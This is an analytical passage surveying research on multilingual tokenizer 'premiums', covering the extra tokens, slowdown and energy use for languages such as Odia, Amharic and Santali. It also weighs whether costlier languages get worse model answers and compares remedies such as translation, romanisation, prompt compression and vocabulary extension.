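Dixit and Dixit (2026), in *The Script Tax*, reported that processing time rose much more than the token count. They ran pairs of sentences with the same content in two writing systems, which they do not identify, through two multilingual models on the same hardware. One version had about 3.4 times as many tokens as the other and took 16.5 times as long, as speed fell from 3.8 to 0.23 sentences per second. The models also predicted hidden parts of the text less well in the version with more tokens.

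Something besides the number of tokens probably contributed to the 16.5-fold slowdown. Dixit and Dixit attribute it to attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. When a model reads a text, the work in this step grows with the square of the number of tokens, so 3.4 times as many tokens would require about 11.6 times as much work. Other parts of the calculation grow only in proportion to length, so 11.6 should be close to the upper limit on the slowdown from token count. The average token counts in the paper, 6.73 to 6.85 per word against 2.10 to 2.35, imply an even smaller token ratio of about 3.

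The two versions may not have matched closely either. As a check, Dixit and Dixit converted text into the other script and back. Restoring the original took 31 character corrections per 100 characters. They regard this as evidence that the conversion did not drive the results, but the error rate is high for a comparison that depends on identical content.

The experiment used mBERT (2018) and XLM-R (2019), which fill in missing words in a text rather than write replies, so it timed reading only. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) is a better guide to the reading speed of current models. It timed models of up to 30 billion parameters on FLORES text in 16 languages and compared general tokenizers with small ones made for a single language. Gemma 3's tokenizer produced 1.61 times as many tokens for Telugu as the Telugu tokenizer did, and the largest model took 1.73 times as long to read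 the text. At that rate, 3.4 times as many tokens would take a little under four times as long.

In the same tests, large vocabularies slowed down mainly the small models. At each step, a model calculates a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The smallest models took about 1.58 times as long with a vocabulary of 387,000 entries as with one of 24,000, while the largest took only about 1.07 times as long. A bigger vocabulary may therefore reduce the number of tokens a language needs without making a small model on a phone much faster.

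Small models are often the only option where connections are poor. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) notes that network access limits online use in the Global South, while offline use depends on whether the model fits in the device's memory and whether the device has enough power for long sessions. Roy and colleagues argue that running a model offline removes the bill per token but not the longer waits or the extra memory use. A pupil using Qwen2.5-7B in Bengali on a school laptop would wait about 4.5 times as long for an explanation as a pupil using it in English on the same laptop.

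### Why a token can take more energy in a long text

Extra tokens take extra energy, and each token can also take more energy in a long text than in a short one. Providers run models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and each GPU serves a group of requests, called a batch, at once. The GPU's memory holds intermediate results for every token in a request so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. Longer texts take up more of this memory, which leaves room for fewer requests in a batch. The GPU uses nearly as much power with a small batch as with a large one, so each token takes more energy.

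Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The 1/W Law* that an Nvidia H100 GPU can serve 256 requests at once if each takes up 4,000 tokens of context, but only 16 if each takes up 64,000. In both cases, the GPU holds about a million tokens in memory. That is enough for about 250 English conversations of 4,000 tokens each, or 50 of the same conversations in a language that needs five times as many tokens. They also calculated that each doubling of the context halves the number of tokens the GPU produces per unit of energy.

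If memory were the only limit on batch size, each token in the longer conversations would take five times as much energy. With five times as many tokens, the total would be 25 times the English figure. This is a worst case, because a GPU often can't make full use of the largest batch that fits into its memory, and a smaller batch then raises the energy per token by less.

Measurements show a weaker but still considerable effect. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on two types of Nvidia GPU. One of their comparisons ran the same model, Qwen 3 32B, on ordinary conversation and on problems that it solved with long reasoning:

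| Qwen 3 32B on one GPU | Conversation | Problem solving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests | 0.25 |
| Energy per token at that batch size | 0.151 joules | 0.312 joules | 2.1 |
| Energy per response | 95 joules | 2,192 joules | 23 |

Problem solving used 11 times as many tokens as conversation and 23 times as much energy. Memory use affected energy use even when both tasks ran in batches of 128, where each problem-solving token took 1.5 times as much energy as a conversation token.

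Chung and colleagues compared tasks rather than languages, but a GPU processes a long reply the same way whatever the reason for its length. In a language with a premium of 5, the average conversation reply would be about 3,100 tokens long. It would take about 475 joules at the lower energy per token, five times as much as in English, and about 980 joules at the higher one, ten times as much. The true figure is probably in between, since 3,100 tokens is well below the 7,035 in the second task. For a reply of a few dozen tokens, energy use would grow roughly in proportion to the premium.

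A provider's cost for Odia text can therefore rise faster than the number of tokens, while the customer pays the same price per token. Providers can reduce the effect by adding GPUs. Chung and colleagues found that running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on two GPUs instead of one could raise the largest possible batch from 64 to 2,048 requests and lower total energy use. However, users receive tokens more slowly when their requests run in larger batches.

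Long prompts can also raise the energy used to generate the reply. *Towards Green AI* (2026) tested ten small models on programming tasks and found that more prompt processing increased the energy per generated token by 1.3% to 51.8%, depending on the model. So a support bot with a long conversation history in Odia could use more energy per token on a reply than it would on the same reply at the start of the conversation.

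Each request uses little energy. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study published by Microsoft, estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for large models in efficient data centres, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. A premium of 5 on all of the text would raise the median to about 1.6 watt-hours, or more if memory were short. The study also estimates that long reasoning and agent tasks use over ten times as much energy as ordinary queries, because they generate more tokens and servers can handle fewer of them at once.

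Token counts are a poor guide to energy use across models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared 82 model configurations on three hardware platforms. Excluding the highest and lowest tenth, energy per generated token varied by a factor of 3 to 10, largely independently of how many tokens a model generated. Gemma 4's tokenizer needs about a third as many tokens for Amharic as o200k_base does, but a model using it would save energy only if it used less than about three times as much energy per token as a model using o200k_base.

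## Whether speakers who pay more get worse answers

An Amharic speaker can pay about seven times as much as an English speaker for the same exchange, and some researchers think the replies are also worse. The double penalty is the idea that languages with a higher token premium also tend to get worse answers. Ahia and colleagues called it "doubled unfairness".

The idea combines two claims. The first is that speakers who pay more also get worse answers. The second is that models answer worse in these languages because the tokenizer splits the text so finely. A better tokenizer would lower the bill either way, but it would improve the answers only if the second claim is true.

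### Compared with English

The overlap is easy to show when the comparison is with English. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that professional translators put into 16 African languages. The questions cover elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law, and each has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers prompted the models to reply with only a letter. The table shows the average accuracy of six of the models, in per cent.

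| Model | English | African languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.6 | 75.6 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0 | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 62.2 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.4 | 54.0 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8 | 51.1 | 34.7 |
| Aya 23 35B | 57.4 | 23.5 | 33.9 |

These models are about two years old, and newer ones probably score higher. Somide lists GPT-4o's AfriMMLU scores for 15 African languages, and the highest, 76.8% for Swahili, is 12 points below the English score. All 15 languages also take more tokens per word than English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, so their speakers paid more than English speakers for less accurate answers.

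This doesn't settle whether a higher premium means worse answers. If it always did, GPT-4o should do much worse in Amharic than in Hausa, because Amharic has a far higher premium.

### Costs and scores in 2023

Ahia and colleagues compared the cost of their experiments in each language with the quality of the results on one fact-checking task and two summarization tasks. They used two correlations, which run from −1 (quality always falls as cost rises) through 0 (no relationship) to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and the Spearman correlation uses only how the languages rank on cost and quality.

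| Task | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | −0.61 | −0.55 |
| Summarizing news in the same language | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Summarizing news in another language | 0.27 | −0.17 |

In fact-checking, the languages that cost more to prompt clearly had worse results. On both summarization tasks, the two measures have opposite signs, and neither is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. These tasks therefore don't consistently support a double penalty of higher cost and worse results.

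Even the weak correlations passed the usual significance test before that correction, which is odd because a correlation of 0.21 needs nearly 90 data points to pass, and the dataset for same-language summaries covers only 44 languages. Each language probably contributed several points, for example one for each number of examples in the prompt. The test would then make the evidence look stronger than it is, because points from the same language are not independent. The fact-checking task used real claims collected in each language instead of translations, so some languages may have had harder claims.

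In 2023, splitting text into many small tokens could also lower quality directly, because it left no room in the prompt for examples, which usually helped ChatGPT. Context windows are now much larger, so this is no longer a problem for short tasks.

### Fifty downward slopes

To test the relationship among African languages, Lundin and colleagues calculated fertility, the number of tokens per word, for 10 of their 11 models. They could not calculate it for o1, whose tokenizer OpenAI had not published. They then fitted 50 straight lines, one for each combination of model and subject, to predict a language's accuracy from its fertility.

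All 50 lines slope downward. The steepest is for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where accuracy is 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. That line predicts an accuracy of about 58% for a language with two tokens per word and 40% for one with three. The flattest, for DeepSeek R1 on global facts, is almost level. Tested individually, 24 of the slopes are statistically significant, and 12 remain so after correcting for the 50 tests.

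Ten of those 12 slopes come from Aya 23, Pixtral 12B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 32B, the four models with the lowest accuracy in African languages. None comes from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1. So the evidence for a link is strongest for models that few people would choose for an African-language service.

Fifty slopes in the same direction are also weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be, because every line uses the same languages. A few languages with high fertility and low scores could tilt all the lines. The number of languages is uncertain too. The fit statistics that Lundin and colleagues report imply 17 data points per line, one more than their 16 African languages. If the extra point is English or French, which have low fertility and high scores, it would make every line steeper.

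Aya 23's mathematics results add to this suspicion. The model averaged 25.8% across the African languages, about what it would get by guessing, so its accuracy should show little real variation. Yet fertility accounts for 52% of the variation on that line, the largest share for any of the 50 lines.

In the workshop version of their paper, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote that fertility "reliably predicts accuracy" and attributed much of the gap to biased tokenization rather than limits in the models' abilities. In the revised version, they describe a consistent link that is significant in about half of the tests. They also acknowledge that high-fertility languages tend to have less training text and that the study can't separate the two effects.

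### No pattern for GPT-4o

Somide expected to confirm the double penalty of higher cost and worse answers, but did not. He compared the token premium of 15 African languages on GPT-4o's tokenizer with GPT-4o's published scores on three tasks: AfriMMLU; AfriXNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another; and AfriMGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows eight of the languages, with accuracy in per cent.

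| Language | Premium (per word) | AfriMMLU | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| Lingala | 1.48 | 60.8 | 45.2 |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 34.8 | 37.0 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| Twi | 1.57 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 56.8 | 59.3 |

Across all 15 languages, the Pearson correlation between premium and average accuracy is 0.04 (p = 0.89), which is not significant. Wolof has one of the lowest premiums and the worst scores, while Amharic has by far the highest premium and middling scores. Without Amharic, the correlation is 0.21, which is also not significant.

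Somide concludes that the data contradict the idea that speakers "pay more, get less", but 15 languages are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.04 runs from about −0.48 to 0.54, so a moderate negative relationship is still possible. The data do rule out a negative relationship strong enough to make the premium a good guide to GPT-4o's accuracy.

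Somide also treats the choice of tokenizer as a free way to save money, because accuracy did not vary with the premium. But a customer can't use Gemma 4's tokenizer with GPT-4o, so switching to the cheaper tokenizer means switching models. The new model may be better or worse in Amharic for many other reasons, and a comparison of 15 languages on one model can't show which.

### One model, one exam, two results

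Lundin and colleagues and Somide tested the same version of GPT-4o, partly on the same exam. Lundin and colleagues found correlations between fertility and accuracy of −0.29 to −0.50, depending on the subject. Only the correlation for geography is significant, and it is no longer significant after the correction. Somide's AfriMMLU scores alone give a correlation of about −0.07, or 0.15 without Amharic, so the other two tasks in Somide's data can't explain the difference between the two studies.

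The choice between fertility and premium can't explain the difference between the studies either, because Somide's premium divides every language's fertility by the same English figure, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Both measures also have the weakness of counting tokens per word, so token counts for whole translated texts might give a different result from either study.

A likelier explanation is that the two studies have very different figures for some languages, especially Amharic. Lundin and colleagues describe Amharic's fertility (tokens per word) as intermediate and put Swahili's among the highest, at 2.8. Somide measured 8.97 for Amharic and 1.87 for Swahili on GPT-4o's tokenizer. At 8.97, the line that Lundin and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o in geography would predict an accuracy of −40% for Amharic, so they must have used a much lower figure or left Amharic out. Camara's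 token counts for Amharic agree better with Somide's.

Including English could also affect the correlation. Adding it, with a premium of 1 and an accuracy of 88.6%, to Somide's 14 Latin-script languages changes the AfriMMLU correlation from 0.15 to −0.17. One language can change the sign because the other 14 premiums all lie between 1.35 and 2.26. A study that includes English partly measures the gap between English and African languages, which is not in dispute. It is weaker evidence on whether Zulu speakers get worse answers than Hausa speakers because Zulu takes more tokens.

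### Training text as a common cause

Even a strong correlation between high token counts and low accuracy would not show that splitting text finely causes errors, since a shortage of training text can produce both. A language with little training text gets few vocabulary entries, so its words are split into more tokens, and the model also learns less about it.

Wolof and Amharic don't fit the pattern of higher cost going with lower accuracy. Somide argues that GPT-4o is cheap in Wolof because the language uses Latin letters, but inaccurate because the model was trained on little Wolof. Amharic costs more because the tokenizer has few entries for its script, but Somide thinks GPT-4o's training text included a fair amount of Amharic news and religious writing, which would explain its moderate accuracy. OpenAI has not published its training data, so this remains a plausible guess.

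DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a tokenizer, so an Amharic question takes the same number of tokens on both. R1, which reasons before it answers, averaged 67.1% on the African languages tested by Lundin and colleagues, compared with 54.0% for V3. A better tokenizer might improve R1's score further, but splitting words into many tokens didn't set a fixed limit on accuracy.

Comparing models on a single language avoids differences between languages, but the models themselves also differ. Ovcharov gave seven models 347 questions on Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Llama 4 Maverick used the fewest tokens per word and had the best score, 57.3%. The correlation between tokens per word and accuracy was −0.43, which is not significant with only seven models. Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron Super 3 used almost the same number of tokens per word, 3.06 and 3.08, but scored 51.0% and 27.7%.

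Ovcharov tested whether adding examples to the prompt helped seven models sort texts in four Slavic languages, and found that the effect depended mostly on the model. With examples, four of the models became more accurate in all four languages, and Llama 4 Maverick became less accurate in all four. Ukrainian takes about 18% more tokens per word than Polish, so this is some evidence against the idea that languages whose words are split into more tokens gain less from examples. But the four languages are related and have similar token counts, so we can't conclude much about Amharic or Odia from them.

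### Counting whole words

The share of words that a tokenizer keeps as a single token may predict a model's scores better than the number of tokens per word. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared several measures of tokenizer quality with the results of seven models on MMLU-ProX, an exam in 11 languages, and found that this share was the best predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in the share was associated with a score about 5.7 points higher, after controlling for the model's size and identity. Tokens per word had a much weaker association, which was not statistically significant.

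Chiu suggests that a word kept whole keeps its meaning in one place, while a model has to put a split word back together from several positions. Splitting words finely could cause errors this way, but average token counts would capture the effect poorly. For example, a language where half the words take one token and half take five has the same fertility, or average number of tokens per word, as a language where every word takes three.

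Chiu also tried to control for the amount of training text, using the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a proxy. The link with whole words weakened only from 5.7 to 4.3 points and remained significant, while fertility still had no significant link. Fertility did become significant when Chiu instead used the share of the vocabulary that belongs to each language's script, so the result for fertility depends on the proxy chosen.

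These figures are less certain than they look. The 77 data points come from only 11 languages, and the statistical model accounts for repeated results from the same language model but not from the same language. The relationship held when Chiu left out each language in turn, so no single language produced it. But all 11 are major languages, including English, French and Chinese. Of those Chiu singles out, Hindi has the least favourable tokenization. The results don't cover the languages with the highest premiums.

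Chiu compared 22 models in English alone and found no significant link between any tokenizer measure and scores on six benchmarks. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B use almost the same number of tokens per English word (1.52 and 1.57), but their average scores were 8.8 and 26.0, so needing few tokens does not by itself make a model good. However, English is a weak test because current tokenizers all handle it well and differ little on it.

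Chiu then compared five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, which share a tokenizer and training data. Making the model ten times larger raised its English score by 34.9 points and its Hindi score by 25.8. The languages with more whole-word tokens generally gained more. Chiu calls this a controlled experiment, but it holds the tokenizer fixed and varies the model size. The languages with more whole-word tokens also tend to have more text on Wikipedia, and a larger model may be able to learn more from a language with more text.

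### Changing only the tokenizer

To find out whether fine splitting causes errors, researchers would have to train two models with the same design on the same documents, changing only the tokenizer. One tokenizer might have thousands of Amharic entries, like Gemma 4's, and the other very few, like GPT-4o's. If the model with more Amharic entries gave better answers in Amharic, the tokenizer would be the cause. Scores in English and other languages that both tokenizers handle equally well would serve as a check. A few training runs with different random starting points would show how much the scores vary by chance.

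The researchers would also have to decide whether to train both models on the same documents or on the same number of tokens. Using the same documents isolates the effect of how the text is split. Using the same number of tokens is closer to what a developer with a fixed budget would do, but the model with the more finely split text would then learn from less Amharic, which could also lower its quality.

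Lundin and colleagues probably overstate the training cost of extra tokens. They calculate that if text took twice as many tokens, training Llama 3.1 405B would cost $420 million instead of $105 million, because the computation in attention grows with the square of a text's length. But developers usually cut training text into sequences of a fixed length. Doubling the tokens then doubles the number of sequences, so the cost roughly doubles.

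Researchers have run experiments of this kind, though mostly on small models. *TokSuite* (2025) trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers, which Chiu considers stronger evidence about causes than any correlation. Chiu cites a similar 2024 study by Ali and colleagues as showing that the choice of tokenizer hardly affects performance in English when the amount of computing is the same. Lundin and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the choice can change performance and raise training costs by 68% in European languages. Both can be true, because English takes few tokens on almost any tokenizer, while a bad one can do more harm in other languages. An experiment on Amharic, Odia or Santali, where token counts differ between tokenizers by a factor of three or more, would be a much better test of the causal claim.

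## Ways to use fewer tokens

Customers can change the text they send or switch to another model, but they can't change a model's tokenizer. Developers can change its vocabulary, though usually only when they train a new model.

### English instructions

The fixed part of a prompt can stay in English, since customers never see it, while the customer's text stays in the customer's language. For the Odia support bot, English instructions save about 2,000 tokens per chat and cut the bill by a sixth.

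Current models seem to handle English instructions well when the rest of the prompt is in another language. *Lost in Compression* (Lukauskas, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini using English instructions with reading passages, questions and answer options in ten languages. It answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and between 87% and 95% in the other languages. Lukauskas did not test translated instructions, so some of that gap could come from mixing languages.

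Adding a line of English to a prompt in another language can make weaker models less accurate and increase token use. Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage*, tested programming tasks described in Turkish, Arabic, Chinese or a mixture of these. To clarify the task, one English line with the name of the required function was put before the untranslated description. This lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 79% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 95% to 76.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed it on GPT-4o. Çolak suggests that the weaker models took the English line as the main instruction and partly ignored the rest. Gemini's answers also became almost four times as long, which nearly tripled the total number of tokens.

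### Typing in Latin letters

Writing South Asian languages in Roman script used to save tokens, but with the o200k_base tokenizer it now saves little except in Punjabi and Sinhala. On DeepSeek's models, it still saves 55% of the tokens in Punjabi, 46% in Telugu and 32% in Hindi, according to Arimbur and colleagues.

Tokenizers built for India usually need more tokens for romanised text than for native script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a tokenizer that needs 1.84 times as many on average across eight languages, with the highest ratio, 2.58, for Tamil. The romanised texts used ITRANS, a systematic spelling scheme that puts capital letters in the middle of words. People rarely type that way on a phone, so the ratio for ordinary messages may differ.

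Romanised prompts can also get worse answers. *Script Gap* (2025) tested five models on health triage (judging how urgently a patient's message needs attention). When the content was identical in both scripts, scores averaged 5.4 points lower for romanised text. On real messages, the drop often exceeded 15 points in Nepali, and some models lost 20 to 30 points in Kannada and Telugu. The real messages in the two scripts may differ in content as well as spelling, so 5.4 points is the better estimate of the effect of script alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only about 3 points.

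Asking for replies in Latin letters causes other problems. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) lists native-script characters in the middle of romanised text, sentences that sound like word-for-word translations, and replies in English. Automatic scores that compare a reply with a reference text can't detect these faults, so the study relied on native speakers. A developer who relies only on such scores may not notice that users find the romanised replies hard to read.

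Somide suggests that developers serving N'Ko readers consider Bambara in Latin letters as a stopgap, since it takes less than a quarter as many tokens per word with the o200k_base tokenizer. This helps only people who read both scripts.

### Translating into English and back

*Linguistic Price Tags*, an essay on the cost of prompting in Chinese and Hindi, proposes "three-step prompting", in which a cheap model translates the prompt into English, an expensive model answers in English, and the cheap model translates the answer back into the original language.

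Suppose the expensive model is GPT-4o and the translator is GPT-4.1 mini, which has the same tokenizer and costs 16% as much per token. A request has 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens when written in English. For a language with a token premium of *P*, a thousand requests cost:

> without translation: $6.00 × P
>
> with translation: $6.00 + $1.44 + $0.96 × P

The $6.00 covers the English exchange on GPT-4o, the $1.44 covers the English text that the translator reads and writes, and the last term covers the text in the user's language. The two totals are equal at a premium of about 1.48, so translation barely saves money for Hindi. The table also shows the cost with Sarvam 105B as the translator, assuming that Sarvam's paid service uses the same tokenizer as its open model.

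| Language | Premium on GPT-4o | No translation | GPT-4.1 mini translates | Sarvam 105B translates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.57 | $9.42 | $8.95 | $7.07 |
| Marathi | 1.82 | $10.92 | $9.19 | $7.10 |
| Odia | 5.01 | $30.06 | $12.25 | $7.12 |
| Santali | 13.72 | $82.32 | $20.61 | $7.26 |

Sarvam's model translates more cheaply because it has lower prices and needs fewer tokens for these languages. But a model that understands Odia well enough to translate it may also answer well enough on its own, and Sarvam 105B would handle the whole exchange for about $0.54 per thousand requests. Three-step prompting makes most sense when the cheaper model can handle the translation but not the task itself.

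The break-even point also depends on the lengths of the input and output. With 5,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the break-even premium rises to 1.90, and translation would cost more than it saves for Hindi and Marathi. The translator has to write the whole document in English, and each token it writes costs four times as much as one it reads.

Translation saves more in long conversations because the translator processes each message once, while the expensive model processes it again with every later request. In the ten-exchange GPT-4o conversation described earlier, translating with GPT-4.1 mini would cut the cost from 28.2 to 7.7 cents in Odia and from 8.8 to 6.4 cents in Hindi.

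Shortening a prompt can cut the total cost by a smaller percentage than it cuts the prompt, because the model may write a longer answer. Çolak ran a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, locally to translate programming tasks into English and remove filler. Prompts shrank by 34% to 47%, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The total cost fell by 12.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.4% on GPT-4o, but rose by 15.1% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers became 42% longer. The answers were computer code, so there was no cost for translating them back.

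### What translation can lose

Lukauskas measured how translation affects accuracy. NLLB-200, a small open translation model, translated passages in five European languages into English, and GPT-5.4-mini answered 60 questions per language about them.

| Language | Tokens saved | Accuracy, original passage | Accuracy, translated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 40% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Latvian | 44% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
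| Finnish | 37% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Estonian | 35% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Lithuanian | 43% | 98.3% | 91.7% |

Translating the passage lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average. The model could answer roughly two thirds of the questions without any passage, and reading the original added about 30 points, so translation removed about a fifth of the benefit of reading it.

With 60 questions per language, the results for individual languages are rough. The score fell by one question in Polish and by six in Estonian. The test also favored the translator, because the passages had originally been translated from English and NLLB-200's developers had used closely related text. Translation took one to two seconds per passage on a laptop, which matters little for overnight jobs but is noticeable in a chat.

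Some translation losses come from differences between the languages. Yoruba uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator has to guess which one to use in a message about a sick relative, and may guess wrong. Hindi has polite and familiar words for "you" where English has one, so the translator has to choose again when translating the reply back into Hindi. The expensive model receives only the English translation, so it can't correct either mistake.

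Translation can also improve answers when the main model understands a language poorly. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, trained two small Qwen models to call a translator only when it helps. They had the model attempt each training question four times from the original text and four times with an English translation, and counted translation as useful if it raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. During training, a correct answer earned slightly more reward if the model had called the translator on a question where translation was useful, and slightly less if the call was unnecessary.

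The trained models rarely translated Chinese or Arabic questions but often translated Yoruba and Zulu ones, although neither Yoruba nor Zulu was in the training data. The smaller model's average accuracy was 8.4 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. The benchmarks cover mathematics and science, where little depends on tone or cultural references, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of requests.

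Translation saves the most money in languages like Santali, for which translators are often least reliable. Somide advises developers to translate only if no model handles the user's language adequately. For a language with a premium of 1.5, the savings are too small to justify departing from that advice. With a premium of 5 or more, translation is worth testing even if a model handles the language adequately, and native speakers should check the results.

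### Removing words from the prompt

Prompt compression shortens a prompt by deleting the words that a small model rates as least important. *Multilinguality at the Edge* lists compression and changing a model's vocabulary as two ways to cut costs after training. Compression should help most in languages whose text takes the most tokens, but Lukauskas found that the common tools work much worse outside English.

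LLMLingua-2, a widely used prompt compression tool, learned which words to keep by training on English meeting transcripts. When it kept about a third of the tokens, English passages retained 57% to 62% of the accuracy gain that the full passages gave over no passage, while Lithuanian passages retained 10% to 24%. With compressed Chinese passages, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly less accurate than with no passage. When the tool kept three quarters of the tokens, GPT-5.4-mini showed a clear disadvantage only in Chinese.

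XProvence, a tool trained on text in 16 languages, showed no such gap in its first version. Its second version was trained on translated text, and at the stricter setting it returned an empty passage for 92% of the Chinese items without warning. Developers can catch failures like this by logging how much of each text the tool keeps in each language.

Translating a passage into English and then compressing it cut the cost to 17–20% of the original. In three of the five languages, answers were more accurate than when the original text was compressed. But accuracy was only 68% to 78%, not far above the model's accuracy without the passage, so this combination saves money mostly by discarding the passage's information.

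### Choosing a model by its tokenizer

Switching models can save more tokens than any change to the prompt, but the saving depends on the language. In Somide's comparison, Gemma 4's tokenizer produces the fewest tokens for Amharic, Qwen 3's for N'Ko and BLOOM's for Yoruba.

A developer can compare the cost of candidate models in an afternoon by running the same few hundred typical messages through each model's public tokenizer or token-counting service and multiplying the token counts by the model's price. This comparison avoids the problems of tokens per word and of different English baselines. The developer still has to check the quality of the answers, which token counts don't measure.

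A surprisingly low token count may mean that the tokenizer is discarding text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) reports that BERT Multilingual, a Google model from 2018, needs only half as many tokens for Shan as for English. The paper attributes this to efficiency, but the tokenizer is more likely replacing whole words with "unknown" tokens. Converting the tokens back into text and comparing the result with the original shows whether words have been lost.

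### More room for neglected scripts

Developers can reduce the premium at its source by giving underserved languages more vocabulary entries, as Meta did between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 and Sarvam AI did with Sarvam-30B. Meta also used far more multilingual text for Llama 4, so comparing it with Llama 3.1 can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Adding a small number of tokens to a model's vocabulary would greatly reduce token counts for some scripts. Unicode reserves 64 positions for N'Ko, and adding those characters as tokens would cut a five-letter N'Ko word and its space from eleven tokens to about six. Somide estimates that 10,000 to 50,000 new tokens for African languages could lower the N'Ko premium to between 2 and 3, but has not tested this.

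Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, trained tokenizers on a fixed amount of text for each language: 120 million characters of English, 30 million for each of 22 Indian languages, 10 million for each of about 56 other major languages and 2 million for each of the rest. They also kept Indian vowel marks attached to their letters so that the tokenizer could learn whole syllables and words.

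### Tokens that span several words

SuperBPE, a method from 2025, starts to allow merges across spaces partway through training. Arimbur and colleagues applied it to their own tokenizer, making the first 160,000 merges in the usual way and then allowing merges across spaces until the vocabulary had 200,019 entries, the same number as o200k_base. The table shows token counts on FLORES-200 sentences, divided by o200k_base's counts.

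| Language | Ordinary merges, 262,144 entries | With multi-word merges, 200,019 entries | With multi-word merges, 524,288 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Marathi | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Odia | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Santali | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| German | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| Russian | 1.12 | 1.15 | 0.97 |

The Odia and Santali gains come almost entirely from the better-balanced vocabulary, since multi-word merges save no tokens in either language at these sizes. Multi-word merges mainly help languages that write many short words separately. In a smaller test with two 40,000-entry tokenizers trained on the same text, these merges saved 14.2% of the tokens in Hindi, 8.8% in English and 3.0% in Marathi. Hindi writes grammatical words such as *ka* and *hai* separately, while Marathi attaches many of them to the noun or verb.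 Languages written without spaces, such as Khmer and Burmese, gain little and lose some of the ordinary merges they relied on.

The new tokenizer also uses fewer tokens for English, so the premium for Hindi falls less than the number of Hindi tokens does. At the largest size, a Hindi text on the new tokenizer takes only 3% more tokens than its English equivalent on GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 24% more than the same English text on the new tokenizer. The Hindi speaker's bill would fall by a third, and the English speaker's would fall by a smaller share.

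*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* estimates that giving each language its own vocabulary size would further even out the token counts of multi-word tokenizers. To build a fairer shared tokenizer, it suggests training one tokenizer per language, each with a vocabulary large enough to reach the same token count on matching text, and then combining them. Combining tokenizers with equal vocabulary sizes would preserve the existing differences in token count.

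Arimbur and colleagues also raise a possible drawback of multi-word tokens. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so packing a phrase into one token leaves less computation per word. Earlier research found that adding meaningless "pause" tokens before an answer improved results, which suggests that a few extra tokens can be useful. SuperBPE reported better English models with multi-word tokens. But Arimbur and colleagues didn't train a language model with their tokenizers, so the effect on answers in Hindi or Odia is unknown.

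### Adding characters to a finished model

Churchill and Skiena tried to reduce the premium without retraining by adding a token for each character that a model's vocabulary lacks. A character that used to take two or three tokens then takes one.

A model represents each vocabulary entry as an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up when it reads the token. In Llama 3.2 1B, the small Meta model they used, each embedding has 2,048 numbers. The model learned these during training, so a new token has none, and the difficulty is to find numbers that make the model treat the new token like the old group of byte tokens. For each missing character, Churchill and Skiena proceed as follows:

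1. Split the character with the original tokenizer and look up the embeddings of its pieces.
2. Run the pieces through the model up to a chosen layer and average the results into a single list of numbers.
3. Estimate which single embedding would produce a similar result at that layer, using the model's existing 128,000 tokens as examples.
4. Store that embedding under the new token.

The simplest variant worked best on average. It skips the model's layers altogether and averages the embeddings of the pieces.

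To test it, they ran FLORES-200 sentences in 12 languages through the model with and without the new tokens. They averaged the numbers in the model's last layer over each sentence and compared the two averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Language | Similarity | Language | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
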